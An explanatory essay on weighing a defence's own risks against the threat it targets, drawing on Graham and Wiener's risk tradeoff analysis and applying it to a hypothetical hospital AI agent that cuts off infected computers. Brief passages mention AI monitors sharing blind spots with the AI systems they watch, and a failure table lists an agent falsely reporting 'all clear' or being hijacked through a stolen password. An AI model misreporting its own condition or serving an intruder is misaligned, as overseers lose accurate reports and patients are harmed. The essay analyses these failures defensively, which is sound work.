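# Comparing the risk of a defensive AI deployment against the threat it is meant to stop

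## Why a defence has to be compared with its threat

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, software that large organisations install to keep attackers out of their computers. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals immediately afterwards, and a median downtime of about five hours among the organisations whose record systems stopped responding. When a cyberattack forces a hospital off its computers, the interruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs about $10 million, according to the 2025 viewpoint *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*.

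The difference between hours and weeks is not enough to show that the software is worth its risks, because the update hit hundreds of hospitals on the same morning and these figures don't show how many attacks Falcon stops in a year. The same difficulty applies to any defensive deployment, meaning the use of a system to prevent, detect or stop a particular threat. How should one weigh the harm a defence causes against the harm it prevents, and when do the defence's own failures outweigh the threat?

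The question arises in automated cyber defence, where software finds attacks and acts against them, often without waiting for a person. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), for example, describes Falcon as a program that uses AI and machine learning to identify and remedy threats. The question also arises in biosurveillance, the collection and analysis of health data (clinic visits, laboratory results, sewage samples) to catch outbreaks early, because a false alarm can set off closures or mass treatment. It arises again when a developer uses one AI system to monitor another and flag or block what it does. The monitor may obstruct harmless work, or may have the same blind spots as the system it watches.

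### Target risks and countervailing risks

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), by the risk analyst John Graham and the law professor Jonathan Wiener. The target risk is the risk that a protective measure is mainly meant to reduce. For Falcon, that is an intruder in the hospital's network. A countervailing risk is the chance of harm from the protective measure itself, such as an update that crashes the hospital's computers.

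Expected loss puts the risks of a defence and its threat on a common scale. It is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $50,000 give an expected loss of $105,000.

The usefulness of a defence that works by detection depends a good deal on the base rate, which is how often the threat is present among the cases the detector examines. Suppose an intruder is behind one login in 10,000. A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of honest logins will raise about a hundred false alarms for every login by an intruder.

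Tail risk is the risk of rare losses far larger than the usual ones, as when an update stops millions of machines after years of harmless updates. An average over the ordinary years will miss this risk. Wiener (2020) adds in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* that the most extreme catastrophes are too rare and too destructive for people to learn from experience. He thinks they make the strongest case for precaution, provided that someone also examines the catastrophes the precautions might cause.

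### From medicine to regulation

Doctors encountered this problem long before regulators did. They call it iatrogenic harm, meaning injury that comes from the medical process rather than the disease. The 2025 study *Global burden and trends of adverse effects of medical treatment, 1990–2021* defines adverse effects of medical treatment the same way. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) recounts a case from the 1840s, when hospital staff were infecting new mothers with childbed fever. Ignaz Semmelweis cut the mothers' deaths from the disease from 18% to 1% by having staff wash their hands in disinfectant before deliveries.

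Systematic counting came much later. For the Harvard Medical Practice Study, trained reviewers went through more than 30,000 records from over 50 hospitals in New York State and found that care had caused an injury in 3.7% of hospital stays; 14% of those injuries were fatal. The reviewers had to separate harm done by the treatment from harm done by the illness, which is difficult because the sickest patients are the most fragile and tend to receive the riskiest treatments. More recent estimates are higher. The 2026 review *Adverse event reporting in healthcare* cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies and nearly 590 million admissions that found 8.6 adverse events per 100 admissions, a little over half of them preventable. Methods vary a lot between such studies, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that hospitals have become more dangerous.

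Clinical decision theory treats the choice of therapy as a choice between gambles. An aggressive therapy may cure the patient or cause a severe side effect, while a milder therapy, or none, makes both less likely. Surgery on the carotid artery, for example, may prevent many fatal strokes and may cause some. Doctor and patient weight each outcome by how likely it is and how much it matters to them, then choose the gamble with the best expected outcome. So nobody can judge a side effect acceptable or unacceptable by itself. Wiener notes that patients with brain tumours accept very dangerous operations but might refuse a headache pill that made them slightly sick.

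Whether a treatment is worth its risk can also change while the treatment stays the same. England made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1853 and voluntary again in 1948. By then, according to Wiener, the vaccine was causing more illness than the nearly extinct virus. Vaccination had helped make smallpox rare, so each further dose could prevent much less harm than before.

The economist Lester Lave carried this way of thinking into regulation in 1981, under the name "risk-risk". Graham and Wiener coined "risk tradeoff analysis" for it fourteen years later, according to Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, who object that the method counts a rule's harmful side effects and leaves out the beneficial ones. *Risk vs. Risk* sorts tradeoffs by what kind of harm the countervailing risk is and whom it falls on. Esty (1996), in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review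 of the book, lists the four resulting types:

| Type | Countervailing harm | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same kind as the target | Same people | Cars that use less petrol are cheaper to run, so their owners drive more |
| Risk substitution | Different kind | Same people | Less chlorine in tap water lowers cancer risk and raises the risk of infection |
| Risk transfer | Same kind | Different people | An airbag saves adults in a crash and kills children |
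| Risk transformation | Different kind | Different people | Removing asbestos protects a building's occupants from cancer and exposes workers to injury |

Only some of the book's case studies count against the protective measure. Eating more fish exposes people to toxic substances that can cause cancer, but that risk is minute compared with the likely reduction in heart disease. If drinking water were chlorinated less, however, the harm from extra infections would probably far outweigh any reduction in cancer.

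### The risk protection frontier

Graham and Wiener also proposed a diagram, which Wiener explains using the example of airbags. It is based on the production possibility frontier from economics, a curve showing the combinations of two goods that an economy can produce if it wastes nothing. In their diagram, the vertical axis measures protection against the target risk and the horizontal axis measures protection against the countervailing risk. The curve, called the risk protection frontier, shows the best combinations of the two that society can reach with its present techniques and resources.

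American passenger-side airbags had saved 332 people by late 1997 and killed 52, 49 of them children. That design sits high on the frontier, protecting adults well and children poorly. If manufacturers made the bags inflate less forcefully, or owners disconnected them, fewer children would die, but fewer adults would be saved. Either change moves along the frontier, trading one group's safety for another's. A "smart" airbag that adjusts its force to the speed of the crash or the size of the occupant does better for both groups. It pushes the whole frontier outwards, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior" change. This is roughly what happened. In 2020, Wiener credited smarter airbags and rules that put children in the back seat with easing the tradeoff.

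Detectors also have a frontier, between threats caught and false alarms. An operator who lowers the alarm threshold moves along it, catching more real threats but getting more false alarms. Shifting the frontier, so that the operator catches more threats at the same rate of false alarms, requires a more accurate detector.

Moving the tradeoff curve outward does not end the tradeoffs. Joseph Lister reported in 1870 that antiseptics had cut deaths from infection after amputation from 45% to 15% at one hospital. But his dressings were caustic and damaged the tissue they were meant to protect. He spent two decades looking for gentler compounds, and surgeons later turned to sterilising their instruments with heat before operating. Such development takes money and time, and until it succeeds somebody still has to choose a point on the old curve.

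### Wiener's rule

Two familiar maxims offer to make that choice, and Wiener rejects both. "Do no harm", taken literally, permits only measures with no countervailing risk at all, and hardly any exist. "Ignore side effects" is his name for the advice of the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that agencies cannot foresee everything and should concentrate on their own task, since other agencies would look after whatever they neglected. Wiener's alternative is to choose the measure with the largest gap between the risk it removes and the risk it adds. He writes this as

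max(ΔTR − ΔCR),

where ΔTR is the reduction in the target risk and ΔCR the increase in countervailing risks.

Take a security product with three settings and some invented figures, in thousands of dollars of expected loss per year:

| Setting | Loss prevented (ΔTR) | Loss caused (ΔCR) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block anything suspicious | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Block only near-certain attacks | 80 | 5 | 75 |
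| Report attacks, block nothing | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The customer must choose the last setting under "do no harm", and would choose the first if they ignored side effects. The middle setting is best by Wiener's rule. The popular test that a measure should do "more good than harm" doesn't help to choose between the three settings, because they all pass it. A countervailing risk matters even when it is much smaller than the target risk, because it can change which option is best.

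Wiener subtracts both the price of a measure and its countervailing risk, and treats them separately because even a free drug would have side effects. If the product costs 72 a year at any setting, the middle setting leaves a gain of 3, while the first setting makes a loss of 2 even though it prevents more than three times the harm it causes.

Studying side effects also takes money and staff, and the threat may go unanswered in the meantime. Wiener therefore wants to minimise the combined burden of deliberating and of the errors that come from deliberating too little. In practice, an analyst keeps investigating side effects until the expense and delay of another inquiry would outweigh the harm it is likely to prevent.

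Wiener admits that deciding which side effects to study is circular, because an analyst needs some idea of an effect's size to know whether it deserves study, and getting that idea is already part of the study. The analyst also cannot safely stop after the first few effects and assume later ones will be smaller, because the indirect effects may be the largest in a tightly connected system. A rough guess at the range of possible findings helps a little. Wiener puts more hope in giving the decision to whichever institution can examine side effects with the fewest resources, though he concedes that good examples are hard to find.

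The rule also counts against a common form of caution, in which regulators make pessimistic assumptions about the target risk. Exaggerating a threat can leave people less safe overall, because it can lead to a more forceful intervention, and more forceful interventions tend to bring more countervailing risk. Wiener cites a complaint by Howard Margolis, another writer on risk policy, that analysts accept flimsy evidence for the target risk but demand proof of the side effects. A security team makes this mistake when it assumes the worst about attackers and the best about its own updates. Estimating both sides pessimistically would be fairer, but Wiener prefers realistic estimates of each.

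### Why institutions neglect side effects

A competent person who bore all the consequences of a protective measure would presumably weigh them. Organisations often fail to, and Wiener mostly blames divided responsibilities. He cites the Harvard reviewers, who attributed 72% of the injuries they found to something other than a physician's error, and later research that linked drug injuries to information that wasn't shared within the hospital, as when one specialist prescribes a drug without learning of an allergy that another has on file. Government agencies are divided in a similar way. An agency that restricts asbestos to prevent cancer has little reason to consider the effect on car brakes, for which asbestos made a very good lining, because another agency is responsible for road deaths. Specialisation saves money and produces expertise, but it also means that the engineers who write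 detection rules answer for the attacks they miss, while if a rule crashes computers, much of the harm falls on customers or their patients.

Countervailing risks are also easy to overlook because people respond to what is recent and visible. Esty's review gives the example of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which caused much more outcry than the steadier damage from burning coal. Lobbying has a similar effect, because those who fear the target risk organise, while the people exposed to the countervailing risk are often scattered or do not yet know they will be affected. Wiener disputes Lindblom's belief that every important interest would have its watchdog, noting that the children killed by airbags had no political voice.

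The total harm from this neglect is uncertain. Wiener does not vouch for each of his examples and says that some claims of perverse side effects are surely exaggerated. He also thinks it almost certain that three decades of American risk regulation had done more good than harm. He offers a plausible mechanism, supported by good data from hospitals and mostly anecdotes from elsewhere.

Graham and Wiener and Esty also disagree about the remedy. Graham and Wiener urge officials at every level to "treat the whole patient", with some modest central oversight. Esty finds this slogan too abstract to be useful. He argues that if narrow specialists cannot see the side effects, someone with a wider view needs authority over them. He prefers a proposal by the judge Stephen Breyer for a small group of expert risk managers who could override the boundaries between agencies.

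## Setting out both sides of the comparison

Suppose six hospitals share a network and a patient records system. Each computer runs ordinary detection software, the hospitals keep offline backups, and their security staff work by day and take turns on call at night. The managers worry about ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can charge for unlocking them. A supplier offers them an AI agent that reads alerts and network traffic, judges which computers are infected and cuts them off from the network within seconds, at any hour.

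Before the managers can calculate whether the agent is worth its risks, they have to decide what to compare it with and then list the harm it could do.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is what would happen without the AI defence, given the protections already in place. For the hospitals, this includes the attacks that would get past their current software and staff, and the damage that would remain after they restored their backups. An analyst who instead assumes an unprotected network will overstate the agent's benefit by counting harm that existing protections would already prevent or repair.

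Suppose burglars try to break into a warehouse ten times a year, and the locks and night watchman stop eight of the attempts. The seller of a new alarm can truthfully say it would stop nine out of ten on its own, but adding it can prevent at most two more burglaries a year. It will prevent fewer if the burglars who get past the watchman are also good at getting past alarms.

The opposite mistake is to blame a defence for harm that would have happened anyway. Wiener gives the example of workers hurt while cleaning up toxic waste. They would have run some risk in any other job, so the cleanup is responsible only for the difference. Hospital staff presumably also disconnect the wrong computer now and then. If the agent takes over some of their decisions, the managers should subtract the mistakes the staff would have made on those decisions from the agent's.

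A baseline is also a forecast, so last year's record may be a poor guide. Attacks will do less damage than they did last year if the group is about to replace its oldest computers, with or without the agent, and more if attackers are getting faster. Once the group buys the agent, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so a range of plausible baselines reflects the uncertainty better than a single one.

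People also react when a defence is refused or a product is banned. After American regulators banned cyclamates, a family of artificial sweeteners, as a cancer risk, consumers turned to saccharin, which researchers then linked to cancer as well. Rascoff and Revesz describe a similar case, in which a federal appeals court struck down an asbestos rule partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had not considered how toxic the likely substitutes were. If the hospitals' night staff would shut down the whole network at the first alert because they had no agent, the baseline should include those shutdowns.

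### Alternatives to full deployment

The managers could buy a weaker version of the agent, which would only recommend a disconnection and wait for the person on call to approve it. This would prevent many mistaken disconnections, but ransomware could spread while that person woke up and found a laptop. After enough correct recommendations, people may also start to approve them without reading them.

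A narrower agent could disconnect office computers but not record servers or anything attached to a patient. Attackers who learned of the limit could hide on the exempt machines. The group could also wait a year and let other hospitals discover the agent's faults, but it would remain exposed to attack for that year and would learn about the faults only if the other hospitals reported them.

Wiener's rule requires an estimate for each of these versions as well as for full deployment. It is often easiest to start with the least powerful version and estimate what each added power changes. For instance, the power to cut off record servers is justified only if adding it improves on an agent that can already cut off everything else.

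### How a defence does harm

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks into four types, by the kind of harm and who bears it. This helps in deciding who should have a say, but it helps an analyst little in finding the risks. Rascoff and Revesz classify the risks by how the measure causes them, which is more useful for making a list. The list below classifies the risks of defences in the same way, including defences against a thinking opponent.

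The most obvious way the agent could cause harm is by acting on a false alarm. A nightly backup may copy and encrypt thousands of files at high speed, much as ransomware does. If the agent mistakes the backup for an attack and cuts off the backup server, doctors may lose access to records, which is the loss the group bought the agent to prevent. Graham and Wiener call this a risk offset, because the same patients suffer the same kind of harm as they would in an attack.

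A defence can also do damage while stopping a threat it has correctly identified. Wiener cites newspaper figures for California, where police conducted 8,074 car chases in 1994. About a quarter ended in collisions, which injured 1,306 people and killed 39, including 12 bystanders. A bystander's death in the pursuit of a suspected thief is a risk transformation, in which a different harm falls on a different person. When the side effect falls on the people the measure protects, it is a risk substitution. For example, the flame retardant Tris protected children in treated pyjamas from burns but raised their risk of cancer. The hospitals face this second kind of risk if the agent correctly finds ransomware on the computer that displays a ward's heart monitors.

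In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a component, supplier, model or assumption. If the agent and the older detection software get their descriptions of known attacks from the same company, an error in those descriptions can make both miss the same attack. Such failures offset some of the deployment's benefit, but their severity varies. A missed attack alone leaves the hospitals no worse off than before, provided they have not dropped other protections, while an update that crashes every computer it reaches, as CrowdStrike's did, makes them much worse off.

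An attacker may also take over the defence. Bunn and Sagan, who study nuclear security, recount an extreme case in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. In 1984 the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi received death threats after ordering a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. Officials added guards at her residence and reorganised its security to stop an attack from outside. Some suggested moving her Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused for political reasons. In October two of them, a long-standing favourite and a newcomer, shot her. Similarly, an intruder who stole the password to the hospitals' agent could use the agent to take all six hospitals offline, without needing ransomware.

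Some defences provoke an adversary or redirect it to another target. Wiener's possible examples include the prohibition of addictive drugs, which may lead to violence among suppliers. Redirection is harder for the organisation that buys the defence to see. If criminals give up on the six hospitals and attack a smaller one nearby, the group records a gain, while a regional health authority might see no improvement. Graham and Wiener call this a risk transfer.

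The economist Kip Viscusi calls complacency a "lulling effect". He argued that child-resistant caps led some parents to stop keeping medicines out of their children's reach. In 1942 the geographer Gilbert White similarly argued that dams led people to move onto the flood plains below them, and that floods then killed more people than before. Rascoff and Revesz, who report both arguments, have doubts about the method behind research on lulling. The worry is still reasonable for the hospitals, whose managers might stop paying for night cover once the agent is running. This would be an offset, because the same patients would be exposed to the same attacks.

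Finally, a power granted to counter a threat can outlast it. England kept smallpox vaccination compulsory until the vaccine was causing more illness than the disease. The hospitals would give their agent permission to read traffic on every computer. If ransomware became rare, the managers might keep that permission and use it to watch their employees, which would replace a risk to patients with a loss of privacy for staff.

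The four labels depend on how the analyst describes the target. An injury caused by a disconnected monitor is a substitution if the hospitals want to prevent computer downtime, but an offset if they want to prevent harm to patients. Sunstein notes in *Health-Health Tradeoffs* (1996) that analysts can draw the boundary of a risk in many ways. He also explains why it matters who bears a risk, even when the total stays the same. People care whether a risk is involuntary, unfairly shared or potentially catastrophic, and an interest group may support a measure because it shifts a risk onto somebody else.

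Some writers would add the price of the defence to the harms, because spending makes people poorer and poorer people tend to die younger. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, estimated that every $7.25 million of regulatory cost might lead to one death. Rascoff and Revesz convert this to $14.7 million in 1999 dollars. They accept such deaths as a form of countervailing risk, whereas Graham and Wiener exclude them because any expensive policy would cause them. For a single purchase it is simpler to leave these deaths out, because the hospitals will already subtract the price of the agent, and subtracting the deaths that price might cause would count part of the same loss twice.

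### More guards, less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear sites added guards, and experts urged Congress to provide still more. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. His argument concerns redundancy, the practice of adding spare components so that a system keeps working when one fails.

Ghaffarzadegan, who later simulated the argument in *How a System Backfires*, explains it with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the aircraft flying if the other one stops. But a fire in any engine may destroy the aircraft, and every added engine is another place for a fire to start. In a guard force, the fire corresponds to a traitor who helps the attackers, and a larger force is more likely to include one.

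Sagan adds two effects that do not occur in engines. Guards may pay less attention when they know that others are watching, which he calls social shirking. Managers who feel safer may take on more dangerous work, which he calls overcompensation. In the hospitals, the person on call might ignore an alert, assuming the agent had dealt with it, or the managers might connect more medical devices to a network they now considered safe.

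Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan had warned that extra guards could reduce security but had not shown that they do. The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If *n* guards each have effectiveness *e* and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one stops the attack is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to Sagan's assumption and to two milder ones that Bunn proposed, in which each additional guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95.

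| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the third guard makes the force slightly less effective and the sixth makes it useless. Under the mildest assumption, extra guards soon stop being worth their wages, but they do not noticeably reduce effectiveness until there are several dozen. Bunn thinks Sagan's assumption is less plausible because many sites employ large forces, and the people who run them evidently do not believe that effectiveness falls to zero after a handful of guards.

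Bunn also describes effects in the other direction. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight, and it could post guards in pairs so that no traitor was ever alone with anything critical. But a site that expands its force in a hurry may overwork its guards or skimp on background checks, and Bunn cites interviews suggesting that some plants did so after 2001.

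In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, the danger of infiltration was the only effect that by itself reduced security as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted guards and made infiltration worse. Overcompensation left the site with no margin when infiltrators appeared, though it did not reduce security directly. Security recovered once managers expanded their capacity for supervision along with the number of guards. These results also rest on assumed numbers, so they show how the effects could combine but provide little evidence of how large they are.

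There is some evidence for the infiltration problem. In their later joint guide, Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. That figure doesn't measure how many thefts the guards prevented, but it does justify treating a defender's access as a danger in its own right, whether the defender is a guard with a key or a program that can disconnect hospitals.

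Bunn suggested using mock attacks to settle the matter. American nuclear sites already held them, with equipment similar to laser tag, and could compare how forces of different sizes performed. Mock attacks will probably miss some of the shirking, because the defenders know they are being tested. The hospitals could run a similar drill by releasing a harmless imitation of ransomware at three in the morning, preferably without telling the night staff.

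### Failure mode analysis and fault trees

Engineers have two standard ways to make a list of harms more complete. Failure mode and effects analysis starts with the parts of a system and works forward to the consequences. For each part, the analyst asks how it could fail, what would happen next, and what would reveal or limit the failure. Part of such an analysis for the hospitals' agent might look like this:

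| What the agent does | How it could go wrong | Effect | What would reveal or limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads alerts and traffic | Mistakes a backup for ransomware | Doctors lose the records | A person must approve disconnecting a server |
| Chooses computers to cut off | Picks an infected computer that runs heart monitors | Nurses lose the readings | An up-to-date register of clinical machines |
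| Carries out disconnections | Obeys an intruder with a stolen password | Six hospitals go offline | A limit on disconnections per hour |
| Installs updates | A faulty update crashes the servers it runs on | Doctors lose the records | Trying updates on a few machines first |
| Reports its own condition | Shows "all clear" after it has stopped working | Staff relax while an attack spreads | Regular harmless test attacks |

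Analysts often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number". This number is a weak basis for comparison because very different failures can get the same result. Scores of 10, 2 and 3 give 60, and so do scores of 3, 4 and 5, although the first failure might kill someone and the second might be a nuisance. The scores are also only rankings, so an 8 for severity does not mean twice the harm of a 4. The hospitals should use the table to find failures, and then weigh those failures by expected loss.

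The table also covers only one failure at a time, whereas serious accidents often require several. A fault tree shows how failures combine. It starts with an unwanted event, such as doctors losing access to patient records, and works backwards to the causes. It joins causes with "and" if all of them must occur, and with "or" if any one is enough.

Without the agent, the hospitals lose the records to ransomware if it gets in (R) *and* the existing software and staff fail to stop it (S):

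R and S

With the agent there are four routes to the same event:

(R and S and M) or (F and N) or (C and N) or U

M means that the agent misses the ransomware, F means that it raises a false alarm about the record servers, and C means that an intruder controls the agent. N means that nobody has to approve disconnecting a server, and U means that a faulty update crashes the servers. Each bracket, and U by itself, is a minimal cut set, a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the event.

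The agent makes the original route harder by adding one more thing that has to go wrong, but it also opens three new routes. If the group requires a person to approve every server disconnection, and neither the agent nor an intruder can bypass that person, N never happens and two of the new routes close. The rule has no effect on U, because a crash can happen without anyone approving it. A staged rollout, in which the group tries each update on a few machines first, would help with U.

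If the causes are independent and unlikely, an analyst can multiply the probabilities within each bracket and add the results. But independence is a large assumption. If managers cut night cover because they trust the agent, S becomes more likely, and the original route could become more dangerous even with the extra condition. The agent may also miss the same attacks as the older software.

Both methods are also less suited to attacks than to accidental failures. Bunn notes that a security system has to withstand intelligent people, who may think of a strategy its designers did not. Organisations therefore employ "red teams", which act as attackers and look for routes missing from the tree.

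### Ancillary benefits

A failure analysis finds only failures, and Rascoff and Revesz make a similar complaint about risk tradeoff analysis as a whole. They argue that analysts look only for countervailing risks and so overlook ancillary benefits, which are reductions in other risks that a measure causes as a side effect. For example, tighter American limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to reduce air pollution, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Constructed wetlands treat waste water and also shelter wildlife and absorb floods. Even thalidomide, which doctors stopped prescribing in 1961 because it caused birth defects, was approved in the United States in 1998 to treat a complication of leprosy.

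Graham and Wiener call such benefits "coincident risk reductions" and expect them to be less common than countervailing risks. Rascoff and Revesz attribute to them the argument that organised groups press officials to move risks onto people with no voice in the decision, while no similar pressure creates benefits for outsiders. On this argument, an official who foresaw such a benefit would either seek the beneficiaries' support in return or scale back the measure to avoid giving the benefit away.

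Rascoff and Revesz reply that this could explain only transfers and transformations, because no group would lobby to exchange one of its own risks for another. They add that rival groups usually contest a regulation, and that a group seeking allies has reason to prefer measures that also help others. Trimming is also often impossible. A rule that cuts sulphur dioxide may also cut greenhouse gases, and an official cannot easily keep one effect and remove the other, and would gain little by trying.

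These replies are enough to rebut any presumption that side benefits are rare. But they do not show that benefits are as common as harms, because Rascoff and Revesz give many examples but no count.

Rascoff and Revesz are more persuasive about how institutions use the method. When the EPA tightened its limits on ground-level ozone, opponents argued that this ozone blocks ultraviolet light and so prevents some skin cancers and cataracts. A court made the agency study this effect, and it concluded that the loss was negligible compared with the gain to health. Rascoff and Revesz argue that judicial and White House review give opponents of a rule opportunities to raise such objections, but do much less to identify neglected benefits. The bias may well be reversed when an organisation buys a commercial product. The supplier of the hospitals' agent has good reason to advertise its side benefits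 and little reason to look for its side harms.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner questioned how many of the alleged tradeoffs are real. In an earlier paper with Krayer von Krauss, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), they had reviewed 88 supposed cases of regulators acting on a false alarm and accepted only four as genuine. That count depends on how they defined a false alarm, and Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that their criteria were questionable and treated many highly uncertain risks as real.

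*The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* (2008), by the same three authors, examines side harms. In some cases, the alleged tradeoff had never existed or occurred. In many others, regulators could have foreseen and avoided it by looking for safer alternatives, assessing the tradeoff beforehand or consulting more of the people affected. Hansen and colleagues concluded that such tradeoffs are not a reasonable argument against precaution. Graham and Wiener (2008) commented on the article, and Hansen and Tickner (2008) responded in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*.

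How often tradeoffs occur in regulation matters less to the hospitals than what the agent would do on their own network. Hansen and colleagues themselves say that sound decisions should always consider reasonable tradeoffs and try to reduce them. So the method survives as a way of searching, as long as the search covers benefits as well as harms. What does not survive is the habit of treating a plausible side effect as a reason to reject a measure before anyone has estimated its size. With AB for ancillary benefits, Wiener's rule becomes

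max(ΔTR + AB − ΔCR),

with the price still to subtract.

The analyst should measure AB against the same baseline as everything else. To do its job, the agent would have to keep a current list of every device on the network, which the hospitals' engineers could also use to find failing equipment. But a simple inventory program could produce the same list without the power to disconnect anything. If the hospitals would otherwise buy such a program, the analyst should count only the money saved by not buying it as a benefit of the agent's list.

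## Calculating the break-even point

The hospital managers now have a baseline, a list of ways the agent could do harm and some weaker versions to compare it with. To apply Wiener's rule, they need figures for the loss each version would prevent and the loss it would cause.

### The deployment rule

A defence prevents loss only when an attack comes, and then usually only part of the loss. Its expected benefit in a year is the probability of an attack, times the loss from an attack, times the share of that loss the defence averts. On the other side are the expected loss from the defence's own failures and its running cost, which the buyer pays whether or not anyone attacks. Deployment is worthwhile if

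p × a × L > q × F + C,

where *p* is the probability of an attack in a year, *a* the share of the loss averted, *L* the loss from an attack, *q* the probability that the defence fails harmfully in a year, *F* the loss from such a failure and *C* the yearly running cost. If the defence can fail in several ways, the analyst adds a *q* × *F* for each. Any ancillary benefit goes on the left.

Dividing by *a* × *L* gives the break-even probability, at which the defence prevents exactly as much expected loss as it causes, with the running cost counted as a loss:

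p* = (q × F + C) / (a × L).

The figures below for the six hospitals are invented.

| Input | Figure |
|---|---|
| Attack that gets past the existing protections (*p*) | 10% a year |
| Loss from such an attack (*L*) | $50 million |
| Share of that loss the agent averts (*a*) | 60% |
| Harmful wrongful shutdown by the agent (*q*) | 5% a year |
| Loss from such a shutdown (*F*) | $20 million |
| Running cost (*C*) | $0.5 million a year |

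The agent prevents an expected loss of 10% × 60% × $50 million, or $3 million a year. It causes 5% × $20 million in expected harm and costs $0.5 million to run, for a total of $1.5 million. The break-even probability of an attack is therefore $1.5 million divided by $30 million (60% × $50 million), or 5%. The agent would still break even if the managers had overestimated the probability of an attack by a factor of two. If that probability is in fact 10%, the agent remains worthwhile until the probability of a wrongful shutdown reaches 12.5% a year.

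Even past its break-even point, the full agent may be a worse choice than a weaker version. Suppose that an agent which only recommends disconnections averts 40% of the loss, causes a harmful shutdown in 1% of years and costs the same to run. It prevents $2 million in losses at a cost of $0.7 million, a gain of $1.3 million compared with the full agent's $1.5 million. But if the attack probability is between 3.5% and 8%, the managers should buy the weaker version, even though the full agent breaks even at 5%.

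The same inequality applies over other periods, such as the few days a hospital has to decide whether to install an urgent security update without testing it.

### The threshold for a single alarm

Once the hospitals install the agent, a smaller version of the decision arises with every alarm. Let *B* be the gain from cutting off a computer that really is under attack, compared with leaving it connected, and *H* the cost of cutting off a healthy one. If *P* is the probability that the alarm is true, acting makes sense when

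P × B > (1 − P) × H,

which rearranges to

P > H / (H + B).

Doctors have used this rule for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived thresholds for treating a patient who might have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* sets out four outcomes, depending on whether the patient is ill and whether the doctor treats. Here, *B* is the difference treatment makes to an ill patient, and *H* is the harm it does to a healthy one. According to *Rational decision making in medicine*, the threshold matters because evidence comes in degrees, while a doctor must either act or not.

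Suppose that a wrongful disconnection costs a hospital $0.1 million and a correct one saves $2 million. These sums are smaller than the yearly ones because most alarms concern a single department. The threshold is 0.1 / 2.1, or 4.8%, so the agent should act on an alarm with even a 5% chance of being real. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a doctor who treats at a 5% probability of disease is accepting that an untreated case is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. By the same reasoning, a supplier who sets the agent to act only above 50% in effect assumes that a missed attack is no worse than a wrongful disconnection.

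Whether an alarm passes the threshold depends partly on the base rate. Suppose, as with the logins earlier, that one event in 10,000 is an attack, and that the agent raises an alarm for 95% of attacks (its sensitivity). The table shows the results for a million events at two false alarm rates (the share of harmless events that set off an alarm).

| | False alarm rate 0.1% | False alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
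| Attacks caught, out of 100 | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Probability that an alarm is true | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Gain from acting on the true alarms | $190 million | $190 million |
| Loss from acting on the false ones | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Best response to an alarm | Act | Do not act |

The break-even point is a false alarm rate of about 0.19%. Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help, because with a 1% false alarm rate, only 1% of alarms would be correct even if the detector caught every attack. Anyone monitoring for a very rare event has this problem, including the operators of BioWatch, the American network that samples city air for biological weapons.

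Pauker and Kassirer also allowed for a third choice, ordering a test first. They derived two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between. In the hospitals, the test is a phone call to the person on call. Suppose that checking an alarm costs *K* in staff time and delay and always reveals whether the alarm is true. Checking is better than ignoring the alarm if *P* exceeds *K*/*B*, and better than acting at once if *P* is below 1 − *K*/*H*. If a check costs $20,000, a person should look at every alarm with a probability between 1% and 80%, including those that are 8.7% likely to be true. The range narrows as delay becomes more expensive. Once a check costs more than about $95,000, as it might when ransomware spreads within minutes, checking is not the best choice at any probability.

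### Vaccinating against smallpox before an attack

After the terrorist attacks of 2001, Americans debated whether to resume smallpox vaccination in case an enemy released the virus, which had been extinct in nature for more than twenty years. This was the same kind of choice as the hospitals'. Vaccinating millions of people would kill some of them, and would save lives only if an attack happened. The break-even probability of an attack is the number of deaths the vaccine would cause divided by the number it would prevent in an attack.

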